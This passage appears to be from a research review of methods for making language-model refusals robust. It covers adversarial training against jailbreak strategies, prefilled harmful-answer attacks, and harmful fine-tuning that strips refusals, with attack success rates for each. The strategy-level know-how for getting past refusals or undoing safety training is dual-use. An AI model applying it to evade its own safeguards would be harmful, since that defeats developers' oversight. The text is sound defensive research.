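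The theorem is correct, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. The loss on a refusal is a negative logarithm, which has no upper limit. If a refusal has ten tokens and the attacked model gives each a probability of 0.001, the loss is 69. With M = 69 and ε = 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 6.9, which is too large to be useful to a developer who wants a loss near 0.1. Clipping the loss would keep M small, as noted in the proof, but the experiments were run without the loss thresholds that CAT originally used.

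The filter is a bigger problem. Even if LLaDA's prompts matched real ones perfectly, so that ε was zero, keeping only the most effective 1.6% would move the distribution a total variation distance of 0.984 from the original. The bound would then be 1.97M, barely below the 2M maximum difference between any two averages that lie between −M and M. The filter can still be good for training, since it resembles forms of DRO that train on the hardest share of the data, but a developer who uses it loses the guarantee.

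The experiments also set the radius of the embedding shift to ten million, so in effect only the number of search steps limited it. With an unlimited shift and a perfect search, every prompt of the same length would have the same worst-case loss, because the search could turn any of them into any other. The generator's quality would then hardly matter. In practice it matters because 20 or 40 steps are too few to find the worst point, so the result depends on where the search begins. The theorem assumes an exact maximum, so it does not describe the benefit of a better generator.

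Finally, the bound covers prompts for harmful answers drawn from their true distribution. It therefore does not address the problem of a developer who has five answers and is missing most harmful answers of the same general kind.

### Learning an attack from one example

*Rapid Response*, by Peng and colleagues, is the most direct test of learning from a handful of examples. It simulates a developer who notices a new attack and wants to block it quickly. The benchmark has six attack strategies: repeatedly rewriting the request with another model, hiding it inside another task, persuading the model to add a warning instead of refusing, listing many examples of compliance, escalating gradually over a conversation, and using ciphers. The developer sees a few successful examples of each strategy, and Llama 3.1 70B writes 1,000 imitations per strategy on different harmful topics.

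The tests then use new harmful behaviours in two ways. Familiar attacks apply the same strategy as the examples. New variants change the strategy somewhat, for instance by using a different cipher or hiding the request in a different kind of task. Five defences use the imitations:

| Defence | What it does with the imitations | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | Trains a language model to separate attacks from harmless prompts | Best on familiar attacks and on new variants |
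| Text patterns | Has a language model write search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on new variants |
| Embedding classifier | Fits a simple classifier to a vector summary of each prompt | Clearly weaker on new variants |
| Examples for the filter | Shows an existing filter the five most similar attacks | Loses less on new variants |
| Defensive suffix | Adds a short reminder to prompts that resemble an attack | Sometimes better on new variants than on familiar attacks |

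After training on one example of each attack strategy, the fine-tuned filter cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of new variants by 93.6%. The text patterns also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold after one example. More examples generally helped, but much of the gain came from the first.

These results are encouraging because six examples in total is close to the five that the fraud developer has, but they concern a different task. The filter started as Llama Guard 2, which already recognised harmful requests, and had to learn what an attack looks like. The new variants also belong to the six known strategies, so the benchmark does not test whether the filter recognises an unseen strategy, and no test adds a new kind of harm.

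The developer also needs plenty of harmless data. The fine-tuned filter was trained on about 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts and as many harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than it had before fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this result may be optimistic, because the harmless test prompts also came from WildChat.

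These experiments measure the value of generation alone, without selecting the worst cases, because every imitation goes into training whether or not the filter already catches it. The fine-tuned filter gained the most, with attack success falling from 12% to about 1.3% in the earlier comparison between copies and imitations. Attack success roughly halved for the text patterns and the embedding classifier, and the defensive suffix barely improved. Writing more imitations mattered more than using a more capable model to write them. Going from the weakest model to the strongest, a range from 8 to 405 billion parameters, cut the attack success rate by about 40%, and the trend was uneven.

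Some of the imitations were no longer harmful. In one, a request for a bomb became a request for a device that warns a community of an emergency. It is still labeled as an attack, so training on it teaches the filter to block a harmless request. Peng and colleagues say that such failures are common but don't count them. A step like DAT's, which checks whether the prompt produces a harmful answer, would probably catch many of them.

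Even with better generation, a developer who waits for examples can learn from an attack only after someone has made it work and the developer has noticed. This is acceptable when each failure does little damage, but in the high-stakes settings that Ziegler and colleagues describe, a single successful attack may already be a catastrophe.

### How many real examples are the generated ones worth?

The benchmark does not measure how many real examples the imitations can replace, but Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) give a rough estimate in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's hidden states as input, to detect spam and dishonesty. They had thousands of negative examples but few positive ones, the kind the probes should detect.

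Adding positives written by a language model improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real positives. By that measure, five fraud requests plus generated ones would work like ten real requests. This gain is useful, but much smaller than hundreds of distinct examples would give, which is what the generated texts appear to be. In bounds that shrink with $1/\sqrt{n}$, going from five to ten examples lowers that factor from 0.45 to 0.32. Adding too many generated positives made the probes worse, perhaps because patterns specific to the generator began to outweigh the real examples.

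The exchange rate may be lower than in *Rapid Response*, where the generated texts and the benchmark's familiar attacks differ from the examples in the same way, by changing the harmful topic and keeping the style. Generated texts can't be deliberately matched to future positives like this when nobody knows how those positives will differ from the examples. Spam and dishonesty also differ from harmful requests, so the factor of two is only a guide.

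Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that, with between one and ten real positives, training on many negatives usually worked better than training on equal numbers of each. So a developer with only five harmful requests can still benefit from thousands of harmless ones. Training a good probe took fewer positives on larger models, which is encouraging for developers working with current models.

### Turning back from a partial answer

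The methods so far generate new requests. If a known bad example includes a harmful answer, a developer can also cut that answer off at many different points, and each cut gives a new example in which the model has to stop partway through. This needs no generator, and the labels are more reliable than with rewording, because continuing the harmful answer is wrong wherever the cut falls.

Ordinary refusal training gives the model little practice at refusing after it has begun to comply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that once a model has written the first few words of a refusal, it already assigns the rest a high probability. If the correct token has a probability of 0.3 at the start, the loss pushes its score up with a strength of 0.7. Ten tokens later, the probability might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05. Training therefore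 mainly changes the opening of the response, and a model that begins to comply continues to do so.

They prove a version of this in which the gradient at a late token is at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where the model gives that token a probability of at least 1 − ε and C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. The bound is informative only when the model is nearly certain. They measured probabilities of around 0.5 for later tokens, which makes the square root equal to one, and the bound would then hold even for a model with no preference for continuing. The measured rise after the first few tokens supports the general idea, but the proof does not show that the effect is large in real models.

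The team demonstrated the weakness by letting a model's answer begin as a refusal, inserting a short harmful passage at a random point, and having the model continue. This led to harmful answers more than 75% of the time on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their remedy, adversarial safety alignment, is worst-case training on such insertions:

1. Take a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer.
2. Choose 32 random positions in the refusal. At each one, cut the refusal and attach the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer.
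3. For every resulting partial answer, compare how likely the model is to continue the harm with how likely it is to start one of four short refusals.
4. Pick the partial answer that most favours the harm, and train the model to return to the refusal from there.

The table compares this with training on plain refusals and with training the model to refuse after a harmful opening. It shows attack success on Llama 2 7B for inserted passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

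| Training | Insertion at a random point, 25 | Insertion at a random point, 100 | Harmful opening, 25 | Harmful opening, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Worst of 32 insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Both kinds of partial-answer training work far better than training on plain refusals. Training on the worst insertion works much better than the other kind against later insertions, and about as well, or slightly worse, against harmful openings. On Gemma, it did worse against openings of every length, with 13.8% compared to 7.1% at 25 tokens.

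The comparison doesn't show how much choosing the worst case helps. The opening-only method always places the harmful passage at the start, while adversarial safety alignment varies the position and also picks the hardest one. Varying the position alone could explain most of the difference, and the main experiments have no run that trains on a single random position. Image experiments suggest that choosing the worst case would add something, since training on the worst of ten rotations beat training on a random one, but the gain may not be the same size for text.

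The new model also resisted attacks on the prompt better than the original Llama 2. On 200 HarmBench behaviours, GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 7.5% to 1%. The original model is the only baseline for these figures, so any extra refusal training might have produced part of the gain.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that a prepared harmful answer is only one of many a model could write. A model can learn to abandon that answer and still continue a different one. In their method, adversarial self-distillation, the model writes its own partial answers.

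Each round begins with automated attacks on the current model, about 228,000 attempts in all. The team keeps the prompts that succeed, up to 16 for each combination of behaviour and attack. The model then answers these prompts, and a frozen copy, the teacher, is given the plain request and the same answer, token by token. Without the attack in its input, the teacher is more likely to switch to a refusal. After every token, training moves the model's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. This part of the loss includes only answers that a grader judges harmful, and a separate term keeps the model close to its old behaviour on harmless requests.

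This continues the idea behind *Rapid Response*, but the developer searches for successful attacks instead of waiting for users to find them. Refreshing the attacks each round also keeps training focused on current failures, which DAT's fixed set of prompts cannot do. For the original Qwen model, GCG supplied most of the successful attacks, but after one round most came from inpainting. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that measuring the benefit of refreshing would require a comparison with a fixed set.

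| Model | Measure | Original | DAT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Any of five attacks succeeds | 100% | 44% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | PAIR succeeds | 92% | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Harmless questions answered | 84.0% | 50.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Any of five attacks succeeds | 100% | 47% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR succeeds | 70% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmless questions answered | 80.0% | 42.4% | 44.0% |

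The improvement over DAT is large, but self-distillation had an advantage in the comparison. It trained on PAIR, GCG, Best-of-N and inpainting, which were also used in the test, although on different harmful behaviours. DAT trained only on inpainting prompts and embedding attacks. The results therefore mainly show that a model can learn to resist known attacks on new behaviours. Repeated requests were the only one of the five test attacks missing from self-distillation's training, and only for Qwen. They succeeded on 29% of behaviours before training and on 1% after either method, so self-distillation did no better than DAT against an attack it had not trained on.

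The evidence on recovering from a harmful opening is mixed. On Qwen, the self-distilled model refused more often than DAT after every length of opening tested. On Llama, both models complied 9% of the time after an eight-token opening, but DAT explicitly refused more often (16% against 6%). DAT's remaining outputs were mostly broken text, such as loops or sudden stops, which is safe but suggests that the model had not learned how to respond after such an opening.

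After DAT training, Qwen also refused almost always with the same reply, which made up 99.66% of its 100,000 answers to unaltered harmful requests. Other refusals became much less likely than before training. Refusals stayed varied with self-distillation because the teacher supplies probabilities for many possible next words instead of one fixed sentence.

The paper's guarantee for turning back is weak for answers of normal length. The model's chance of eventually refusing differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where K is the expected divergence between the two, summed over all remaining tokens. If the divergence is only 0.01 per token and 100 tokens remain, K is 1 and the chances may differ by up to 0.71. If the teacher refuses 90% of the time, the model's guaranteed refusal rate is then only 19%. The bound also gives no useful guarantee for partial answers from which the teacher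 itself would fail to turn back.

Some of this robustness comes from refusing harmless requests as well. In a one-round test on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of the XSTest questions when training included the harmless data and none when it did not. The full training on Qwen included that data, but the model still refused most of these questions. It refused 68% of harmless prompts containing words with a second, violent meaning, compared with 8% before training and 20% for DAT. When asked how to end a Python process, it called the request inappropriate but then gave the commands.

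## Can the method stop a model from learning harm in later training?

The defences described so far protect a model only while its weights are unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning changes them and can remove the model's refusals. The model usually remains good at ordinary tasks, so tests of its usefulness may not reveal the change.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service runs the training itself on data its customers upload, so a customer can mix harmful examples into the data but doesn't control the procedure. If a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can choose the data, the training method and how long to train.

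### From the worst prompt to the worst update

Earlier methods searched for the most harmful change to a prompt or to the vectors it produces. To prepare for harmful fine-tuning, the search can change the model's weights instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta+\delta)$$

Here δ is a change to the weights, and $y_i$ is still the refusal paired with request $x_i$. If the worst-case loss is low, the model keeps refusing after any weight change of length at most ε. An attacker ends up with a single set of weights, so one δ has to weaken the refusals of all five fraud requests, whereas previously each request could have its own worst variant.

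Tiansheng Huang and colleagues introduced two early methods of this kind in 2024. Vaccine shifts the outputs of the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, while the model learns to refuse. The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning makes these outputs drift, so a model that still refuses when they shift should be harder to corrupt. Booster simulates one step of harmful training on the model's weights and penalises the model according to how much it would learn from that step.

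### One simulated harmful step

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines the two methods in VaccineBooster. Let $L_h$ be the loss on harmful answers, which falls as the model learns to give them. Each update has five steps:

1. Compute the harmful gradient $g_h$, the gradient of $L_h$ with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ε against that gradient, as an attacker would.
3. Compute the harmful gradient again at the new point, call it $\tilde g_h$, and restore the original weights.
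4. Shift the attention outputs a distance ρ in the direction that most raises the loss on refusals, and compute the safety gradient $g_s$ with the shift in place.
5. Update the model with the safety gradient plus λ times the difference between the two harmful gradients.

In symbols, the simulated step and the final gradient are

$$\tilde\theta=\theta-\varepsilon\,\frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert},\qquad g_{\text{final}}=g_s+\lambda\,(g_h-\tilde g_h)$$

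The difference is useful because $L_h(\theta)-L_h(\tilde\theta)$ is the progress an attacker would make in one step. If we ignore how the step depends on the weights, the gradient of that progress is $g_h-\tilde g_h$, so moving against it reduces the attacker's progress. To first order, the progress equals $\varepsilon\lVert g_h\rVert$. Booster's term is therefore close to a gradient-norm penalty, like the one discussed earlier for inputs, but applied to the weights and the harmful loss.

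In an invented example, a model has two weights, u and v, and the log-odds of the harmful answer are u times v. With u = 2 and v = −2, the log-odds are −4, so the model gives that answer 1.8% of the time.

| Point | Weights | Harmful loss | Harmful gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the simulated step | (2, −2) | 4.02 | (1.96, −1.96) |
| After a normalised step of 0.5 | (1.65, −1.65) | 2.78 | (1.54, −1.54) |

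The difference between the gradients is (0.42, −0.42). Moving against it brings both weights closer to zero, where each has less influence on the answer and a harmful step has less effect. But this also makes the harmful answer more likely. The gradient of the refusal loss, (−0.036, 0.036), points the opposite way. With λ = 0.001, the default in VaccineBooster, the refusal gradient is about 86 times as long as the added term. With λ = 0.1, the added term would be slightly longer, and the update would weaken the refusal. The penalty can't work alone, because the model can reduce it most easily by learning the harm in advance, which leaves an attacker nothing to teach.

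### What normalisation fixes and what one step misses

As in the search over inputs, normalisation keeps the step from shrinking with the gradient. If the defence works, the harmful gradient should shrink, and without normalisation the simulated attacks would weaken too.

Even with normalisation, the developer doesn't know how far an attacker will fine-tune the model. Harmful fine-tuning can take thousands of steps, each following a new gradient, and weights on a flat stretch of the harmful loss may have a steep slope just beyond it. In the two-weight example, one step raises the probability of the harmful answer from 1.8% to 6.2%, but four steps raise it to over 40%.

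The experiments with VaccineBooster are too small to show how well it works. The team trained Llama 2 7B to refuse, using 5,000 requests paired with refusals and 1,000 harmful examples for the simulated steps. They then fine-tuned it on 500 other harmful examples and tested it with ten harmful prompts. Every version had refused all ten before this fine-tuning. The moderation score in the table comes from an OpenAI system that rates content from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

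| Defence | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine's part only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster's part only | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 20% | 0.315 |
| Both, repeated | 40% | 0.329 |

The paper interprets this as a trade-off, with Vaccine's part making the content safer and Booster's part preserving refusals. It also acknowledges that the gap between five refusals and two could easily be chance. Repeating the same configuration doubled the number of refusals. The refusal count is also crude because it includes any answer containing a word such as "illegal", even if the answer then complies. There was no undefended model for comparison, so the results don't show that any of these defences helped.

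The best evidence for the trade-off is that increasing the shift in the attention outputs from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, while refusals stayed at 40%. But increasing λ had no clear effect on refusals, although the part of the method taken from Booster was supposed to protect them.

### Antibody

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, use a penalty similar to Booster's before release and then add protection during later training. They measure the sharpness of the harmful loss, which is the most that a weight change of length ρ could lower it:

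$$S(\theta)=L_h(\theta)-\min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert\le\rho}L_h(\phi)$$

Low sharpness should leave harmful examples with small gradients, so the model learns little from each one. The team estimates the minimum with a single normalised step, which gives the same gradient difference as Booster. The main change is that λ varies, staying at zero whenever ordinary refusal training already reduces sharpness enough and otherwise being only as large as necessary. Another loss term trains the model to refuse even after the simulated harmful step.

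When a customer's data arrives, Antibody compares how likely the model is to give the customer's answer $y_i$ with how likely it is to give a standard refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i=\ln\frac{P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{P_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The weights have the same form as in WARDEN but favour the examples with the highest scores $r_i$ instead of the highest losses. In a batch of two with τ = 1, a harmless example with a score of 2 gets 95% of the weight and a harmful one with a score of −1 gets 5%. The weighting depends on the model still recognising harmful requests, so the training before release includes refusals after a simulated attack.

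The main test fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them school mathematics problems and 20% harmful. A moderation model checked the answers to 699 harmful prompts, and the harmful score is the share of answers it flagged.

| Defence | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% |
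| Antibody, sharpness penalty only | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Antibody, with reweighting added | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Antibody, complete | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The complete method did very well here, and the result is averaged over three random seeds, which makes it more reliable than a single run. However, the sharpness penalty alone did worse than Booster, so the experiment doesn't show that adjusting λ helps. The largest improvement over Booster came only after the team added reweighting. A company that runs the fine-tuning can use reweighting, but a developer who publishes the weights can't make an attacker use it.

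Antibody was also less effective when the harmless data consisted of general instructions. Its harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 11.4% for Lisa, a defence that keeps returning to refusal examples during fine-tuning. General instructions may resemble harmful requests more than mathematics problems do, which would make the scores used to separate harmful from harmless examples less useful. This run also made 100 passes through the data instead of 20, which could explain the difference, and it used only one seed.

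### Protecting the refusals that fail first

Some refusals are easier to remove than others. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data and repeatedly checked which refusals from its safety training had turned into harmful answers. They labelled a training example vulnerable if its refusal ever turned harmful. Many of the same examples failed under different fine-tuning tasks, so a developer could identify them without knowing the attacker's data. Even fine-tuning on harmless data removed some refusals, about half as many as data with 10% or 20% harmful examples.

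Their method, VAA, then repeats the safety training with group DRO, treating the vulnerable and the remaining examples as two groups. It draws more often from the group with the higher loss. For group i, that loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_i\!\left(\theta+\alpha\frac{\nabla\ell_i}{\lVert\nabla\ell_i\rVert}\right)$$

where $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient with respect to the weights and α is the size of the step. The simulated attack moves the weights in the direction that most damages that group's refusals, whereas Booster's step follows the gradient of the harmful answers. During training, λ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns to refuse and then to keep refusing under the weight change.

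The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four kinds of data, each with 10% harmful examples. The table gives the harmful scores.

| Defence | Film reviews | News topics | Mathematics | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 32.9% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 30.5% |
| Vaccine | 27.7% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 32.5% |
| Booster | 25.9% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| VAA | 20.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 27.1% |

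VAA did best on every task and kept accuracy on the harmless tasks about the same or better. But after fine-tuning, a fifth to nearly a third of its answers to harmful prompts were still harmful. On film reviews, removing the groups raised the share of harmful answers from 20.0% to 26.4%, so the groups account for about half of the improvement over ordinary training. Randomly swapping a tenth of the examples between the groups raised it only to 21.1%, which suggests that the group labels don't have to be very accurate. Labels from one model also seem to work for training another. Training Qwen2.5 7B with labels from Llama 2 led to 22.1% harmful answers after five passes of fine-tuning, compared with 33.1% for ordinary training.

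The reason the groups help is less clear. Chen and colleagues argue that vulnerable examples fail because they are too rare in the safety data. But drawing more often from the smaller group at a fixed rate gave a harmful score of 28.6%, worse than using no groups. So the changing sampling rates seem to matter, not just how often the model sees the rare examples.

### Simulating a longer attack

Averaged over four tasks, Booster reduced the harmful score from 33.6% to 19.0% in the Antibody experiments but did not in the VAA experiments, where it scored 34.8% against 34.5% for ordinary refusal training. One likely reason for the difference is that the Antibody experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, whereas the VAA experiments let fine-tuning change every weight. The studies also differ in other training settings.

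*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also reports that Vaccine and Booster do little against fine-tuning that changes every weight. Its own method, PATCHER, replaces the single simulated step with hundreds. It trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps on

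$$\alpha\,L_s(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_s(\theta)$$

where $L_s$ is the loss on refusals and α is 0.5. The model therefore learns to refuse both as it is and with the harmful change added. The whole cycle runs 15 times. Reusing δ keeps the cost manageable, since the simulated attacks take 4,500 steps in total, whereas a new attack before every defensive update would take 4.5 million. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary refusal training.

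The paper supports the longer simulation with a bound on the relative error in the defender's gradient. For a sufficiently small learning rate η, the error is at most about

$$\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

$T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks. $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful and refusal losses can change, and G limits the ratio of the gradients' lengths. Simulating more steps reduces only the second term. With a real attack of 2,000 steps, increasing the simulated steps from 50 to 300 shrinks the gap in that term from 1,950 to 1,700, or 13%. Robustness improved much more than this in the experiments, so the bound explains little of the benefit. The bound also assumes that the defender and attacker use the same harmful data.

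The following tests fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, on data that was 20% harmful. The figures are attack success rates on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful prompts, averaged over five seeds. The harmful fine-tuning examples came either from the source PATCHER used for its simulation or from a different one.

| Training | AdvBench, same source | HEx-PHI, same source | AdvBench, different source | HEx-PHI, different source |
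|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0% | 58.6% | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 71.7% | 84.5% | 71.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 63.9% | 77.7% | 67.9% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 26.5% | 71.4% | 57.3% |

PATCHER gave strong protection when the harmful data came from the same source, but much less with the different source in the table. With a third source, attack success on AdvBench fell from 70.4% to 37.1%, so the loss of protection varies. Simulating several steps isn't enough by itself. With TAR, an earlier method that simulates a new multi-step attack for every update, attacks using the familiar source still succeeded 91.2% of the time on AdvBench.

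Training against harmful weight changes also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. GCG's success rate fell from 53.5% with ordinary refusal training to 15.0% with PATCHER. The rate for PAIR, which rewords prompts, fell from 95.5% to 53.5%. With latent adversarial training, the rates were 47.0% for GCG and 55.0% for PAIR. A weight-based method can therefore help against unseen prompts, though PAIR still succeeded more than half the time against PATCHER.

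Another way to avoid simulating a full attack is to train a second network to produce harmful weight changes directly. In *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025), this network takes the defended model's internal activations as input and generates a LoRA patch. The two networks are trained in turns, so the defended model is trained against new patches as the second network improves. *AntiDote* reports that the largest reduction in harmful score was 78% compared with ordinary refusal training.

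### What happens when harmful training continues?

Most tests of these defences stop after a fixed amount of training, but an attacker with the weights can keep going. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences, including Vaccine, Booster and VAA, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some of the others are designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. The team fine-tuned every model for three passes over harmful data and measured general ability and harmfulness, which the StrongREJECT grader scored from 0 to 1, at 21 points along the way.

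In all 72 runs with a defended model, harmfulness rose between release and the end of training, by 0.372 on average. This count alone is a weak test, because it includes a rise of only 0.022. More worryingly, in the most aggressive of three training settings, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 ended almost as harmful as the undefended version, at 0.515 to 0.527 compared with 0.528. The harmfulness of Llama 2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while the model's general ability improved.

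VAA on Zephyr was an exception, as the model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But the defence had already reduced its accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning questions from 66.4% to 42.5% before the attack. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. A model that had lost so much ability would be less useful to an attacker, but if the defence caused the loss before release, the model would also be less useful to everyone else.

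The study ran each combination of defence, model and setting only once, and all the harmful data came from a single collection. It didn't test the newer defences Antibody, PATCHER and AntiDote, so its results are strong evidence only about the earlier ones.

Protection can also fail when later training differs from what the defender simulated. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that prepare a model to resist learning a chosen capability. Most experiments used image models, and a typical capability was imitating a particular artist's style. The team measured protection as the percentage by which a method lowered performance on the unwanted task after fine-tuning, compared with a fine-tuned unprotected model.

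A method that covers several artists at once gave average protection of 20.8% when the attack resembled the simulated one. Protection fell to 8.2% after one kind of change to the attack and to −5.3% after another, where the negative value means that the protected model learned the style better than the unprotected one. Preparing for some of the changes in advance did not restore the protection. Image models are only indirect evidence about chatbots, but the pattern matches PATCHER's weaker results on harmful data from another source.

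### Prevention or delay?

For models with published weights, the evidence suggests that the method delays harmful learning, perhaps only briefly. Zloczower and colleagues found that most defended models became more harmful during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as undefended ones. This is expected, because the objective trains the model to keep refusing after weight changes of a limited size or a short simulated attack, and an attacker can exceed those limits. Refusal training also leaves most of the harmful knowledge in the model, so the attacker may only need to restore access to it. Even the biology knowledge that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained a model to forget came back within 20 steps.

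Delay can still help if it makes misuse more expensive or stops people with little time or skill. But a developer deciding whether to publish weights shouldn't rely on it, because one successful attacker can share the altered model with everyone else.

A company that runs the fine-tuning is in a better position because it can limit the length of training, reweight suspicious examples at every update and test the model before returning it. Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10% even after 100 passes through the mathematics data, while Booster's rose considerably. More aggressive training still weakened Antibody, so the company would have to control the training settings as well as the data.

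Having only five examples makes the defender's task harder in both settings. VaccineBooster used 1,000 harmful examples to simulate its attacks, and VAA started from 2,000 examples of refusals. A developer could simulate an attack with five fake bank emails, but the weights would change mainly in ways that help the model write those emails. An attacker who trained the model on forged invoices could move the weights in a direction that the defence did not cover.

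## How can one tell whether the harm or the examples were learned?

A low training loss does not show whether a model has learned to recognise fraud or only what the five known requests look like. To find out, a developer needs test requests that differ from the training data in known ways, including new kinds of attack and new kinds of harm.

### Holding out attacks and harms

The fraud developer could run three separate tests. New paraphrases of the fake bank email requests would test the model on new wording. If training covered only changes of tense, the same requests in a cipher would test it on a new kind of attack. Plain requests for a forged invoice would test it on a new kind of harm. A model can pass one test and fail another, so a single average would be misleading.

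The held-out attacks should work differently from those in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the training attacks place an unchanged harmful request inside a longer prompt. The unfamiliar attacks used for testing include six that rewrite the request and one that places it inside a prompt with an unusual structure. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts by leaving out one whole dataset at a time. This is a stricter test than a random split, because prompts from one source often share a style that a classifier can learn.

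Kinds of harm are harder to separate because they overlap. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to use one harm, X, and test on another, Y. A judge model labels each example with every category that applies. The team keeps only examples in X but not Y, checks them by hand, and removes anything in X from the test set for Y. The experiments prune a model's weights instead of training it, but the procedure would also suit a training experiment. The team required at least 50 examples after filtering, ten times as many as the fraud developer has.

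Results on held-out harms are mixed. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a prompt classifier on four risk topics that were missing from its training data. On three of them, the classifier did about as well as it did with full training, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained vision-language models on one kind of harm at a time. Some protection carried over each time, but the amount depended heavily on the test. After training on direct harm alone, a model refused 73.4% of requests in a test of bias. After training on bias alone, it refused 78.5% in a test of direct harm but only 25.6% in another unfamiliar safety test.

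A total score can hide such gaps. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), economic harm made up 3.4% of the training prompts and physical harm 12.2%. After standard preference training, the model gave harmful answers to 32.6% of the test prompts about economic harm and 8.3% of those about physical harm. Two categories are too few to show that the shortage of examples caused the difference, but a developer worried about fraud would want to see the economic harm result separately.

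The same paper offers a way to check whether test prompts differ from training prompts. It trains a simple classifier to guess which set a prompt came from. The score is how often the classifier can correctly tell which is which when given one prompt from each set. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the classifier scored 0.503 on two halves of the training data. A test set that scores close to this probably contains little that is new. A high score is harder to interpret, because the prompts may differ only in style.

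The model may also have been trained on a public test set before safety training began. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) points out that pretraining text may already include public safety data. Its team therefore built a new collection by hand, with 98 harmful examples, and confirmed that no prompt exactly matched their earlier data, though this check would miss paraphrases.

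### Does training need adversarial variants?

To measure what the search for the worst variant adds, a developer should train at least three models from the same known bad examples and retain set. The first uses the original examples without variants, the second uses random variants, and the third uses the worst variants. All three need equal compute. If the search makes each update take eight times as much compute, the models trained without it should get about eight times as many updates, or use the extra compute for more variants. Otherwise, the additional compute used for the search could explain the result.

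Each version also needs several training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained with the same recipe fail on different prompts, although changing the safety data altered the pattern of failures more than repeating the run did.

Tests should also vary the number of examples, because a method may help with five and add nothing with 500. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), a quarter to a half of the available attack examples usually gave about as much protection as all of them, but this doesn't show how much protection a handful would give.

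*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the fraud developer's position, using 15 harmful and 15 harmless training examples. Its defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model reads the prompt, the defence scales the outputs of 20% of the attention heads, the separate units within the attention layers, each by a factor between one fifth and five. Training determines which heads are scaled and how the factors depend on the prompt.

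The team varied the kind of harmful example used in training and tested five models on 2,115 new harmful prompts, divided equally among nine attacks. The table gives averages over the five models. The three middle columns show the share of harmful prompts that the models rejected, and the last column shows over-refusal on harmless questions from XSTest.

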